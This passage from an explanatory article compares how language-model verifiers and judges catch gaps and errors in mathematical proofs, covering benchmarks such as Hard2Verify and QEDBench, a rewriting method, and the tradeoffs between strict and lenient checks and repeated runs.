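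The main results are for proof writing. A model trained with the verifier's scores, and able to check its own work, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Experts graded these proofs, so the verifier probably helped the model avoid serious gaps. But the model also checked each candidate proof up to 64 times, and Shao and colleagues don't report what share of gaps the verifier catches. That share can't be calculated from the verifier's scores, because a severe omission, a false step and an answer to the wrong question can all earn 0.

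Hard2Verify, OPV and DeepSeekMath-V2 would probably give different labels to version B of the rectangle solution. Its list of cases is incomplete, but one more sentence would complete it.

| Labels | Rule for gaps | Likely label for version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | A missing case is a fault | Faulty |
| OPV | A gap that two or three sentences would repair is tolerable | Sound |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Omitted details lower the score to 0.5, severe omissions to 0 | 0.5 |

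### What these verifiers learned from

Few of the verifiers in these tests learned from planted errors, as far as their published descriptions show.

| Verifier | Training for verification |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels that combine continuation success rates with a language model's judgements |
| OPV | Experts' labels for the first faulty step in condensed model solutions |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for whole proofs by a model, and later automatic scores |
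| GPT-5 and the other general-purpose critics | Only instructions from the testers; the makers of closed models don't disclose their training data |

None of these descriptions mentions single-step edits, though the undisclosed data could include them. The scores show how hard natural solutions are for a range of verifiers, but they can't show whether training on single-step edits makes verifiers better or worse at finding gaps. SPC, which was trained on such edits, improved on natural errors overall, but nobody has published its recall on gaps. The process reward model caught less than a quarter of the missing prerequisites planted in PRMBench, so it struggles with planted errors as well as natural ones.

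### Scores for 2026 models

Newer models catch more of the faulty steps in Hard2Verify. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini on the solutions eight times and counted a step as faulty if any run rejected it. This caught around 90% of the faulty steps. GPT-5 had caught 78.7%, but in a single run, and the eight-run method also counts a false alarm from any run.

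An alternative to direct checking makes the support for each claim explicit. A model first rewrites the proof as small units, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. It then checks each unit separately, assuming that any other results the unit uses are correct. A final pass selects the objections that matter and assigns them to steps of the original solution. This method caught about as many faulty steps as direct checking, with 28% fewer false alarms per solution.

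In one example, from a 2024 olympiad problem, the method exposed an unjustified leap. The solution proved that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d, but later assumed that all the nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The model detected that the new claim was stronger than the proved statement when the two were next to each other in one unit. Barkallah and colleagues trained none of the models for this task, and they don't report how many of the errors they caught were leaps.

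The rewriting can change the proof, so another check compares the rewritten version with the original. Performance fell when the researchers removed this check, and also when they had the model judge each original step in isolation.

The researchers also built a harder test from the solutions and referees' reports in First Proof's second batch, where referees had complained that systems glossed over the hardest steps. The test contains 16 solutions with 24 errors. In one of these errors, the solution asserts without any calculation that an operation reverses a certain relation. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% with the rewriting method, a difference of about three errors. In both cases, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. Barkallah and colleagues had left out solutions on which the referees disagreed, which probably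 removed some of the most debatable gaps.

Both versions of this test checked whether the proof addressed the assigned problem before looking for errors. A step-by-step check can miss that a proof addresses a different problem, but there is no separate score for how well this first check worked.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared language-model judges with 48 experts on more than 1,300 university-level mathematics proofs written by five models. Both the judges and the experts gave scores from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers consider the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The judges were also general-purpose models that followed written instructions.

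One graph theory problem concerned the dual of a network drawn on a flat surface, which has one point for every region of the drawing and one link across every original link. If the network is connected, the regions of the dual match the original points one for one. Models assumed this match instead of proving it, and ignored the requirement that the network be connected. The match fails for two separate triangles, which have six points and divide the surface into three regions. Their dual has three points and six links, so its drawing has five regions instead of six. Gonzalez and colleagues found that experts penalised missing assumptions like this, while the judges often gave credit for a persuasive structure.

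### Missed gaps and rejected proofs

A verifier that requires more justification can catch more gaps, but it will also reject more sound proofs. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had to filter for complete solutions before comparing proofs for qualities such as brevity. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open general-purpose model, to check that the final answer was right and that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. They compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of the stronger GPT-5.4.

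The two disagreed on 17 solutions. When the researchers examined these by hand, they sided with GPT-OSS-120B on four and GPT-5.4 on 13:

- On ten solutions, GPT-OSS-120B had overlooked the omission of an important step.
- On two, it had rejected a sound argument that reused the same pattern several times without spelling out the analogy.
- On one, it had rejected a solution that correctly noticed a mistake in a reworded geometry problem and made an extra assumption to recover the intended question.

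The filter was therefore right on 187 of the 200 solutions, or 93.5%, if it and GPT-5.4 were never both wrong about the same solution. Petrov and colleagues examined only the solutions on which the two models disagreed, so an omission that both missed would count as a correct verdict. They add that most of the ten incomplete solutions used an approach that could plausibly have led to a full proof. A few such solutions do little harm to their comparison of writing styles, but they are the most important errors for someone who needs to know whether a theorem has been proved.

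A smaller model that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained to judge whole proofs did no better on the same 200 solutions, judging 71.5% of them correctly. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the problems were harder and the solvers stronger than in the model's earlier tests. A verifier trained on natural errors can become less accurate as the models that make the errors improve.

The two rejected arguments show that a verifier can be too strict. Mathematicians often write that a second case works in the same way as the first, and an expert may prefer the shorter version. The Hard2Verify rule handles this well because it allows a step to rely on an analogy if the analogy holds. A verifier that required every repetition in full would reject good proofs and, if researchers used it as a reward in training, would encourage models to write longer ones.

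In QEDBench, the same judge can be too lenient on some proofs and too strict on others. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of 100 proofs, it would wrongly pass about 13 and wrongly fail about eight. Its overall pass rate of 72.2% is the closest of any judge's to the experts' 67.7%, but only because many of these mistakes cancel out.

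Whether judges score too generously or too harshly also varies by subject. In combinatorics, several judges were much more generous than the experts. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were on average 0.14 below the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues attribute to experts accepting familiar steps that a solution doesn't write out. Making a judge stricter in every subject would therefore reduce overly generous scores but increase overly harsh ones.

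Stricter instructions may not have much effect. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second set of rules that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had graded by the first set of rules, so a judge that followed the second set perfectly should have agreed with them less. But the average scores across all the judges also fell only slightly, for example from 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

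Repeating the check gives more direct control. Suppose a verifier notices a gap in 30% of its runs and rejects a sound step in 5%, and that the runs are independent. If one rejection in eight runs is enough to reject a step, the verifier catches the gap with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, but also rejects the sound step with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If five rejections in eight runs are required, it almost never rejects the sound step, but it catches the gap only 6% of the time.

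This may be why two experiments with repeated checks had different results. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by GPT-OSS-20B and found almost no improvement, although letting the model reason for longer in a single run raised its balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Barkallah and colleagues acted on any single rejection, and recall on the Hard2Verify solutions rose as they added runs. Repetition helps only with gaps that a model detects in some runs, though, and extra runs of direct checking found almost nothing new on the First Proof solutions.
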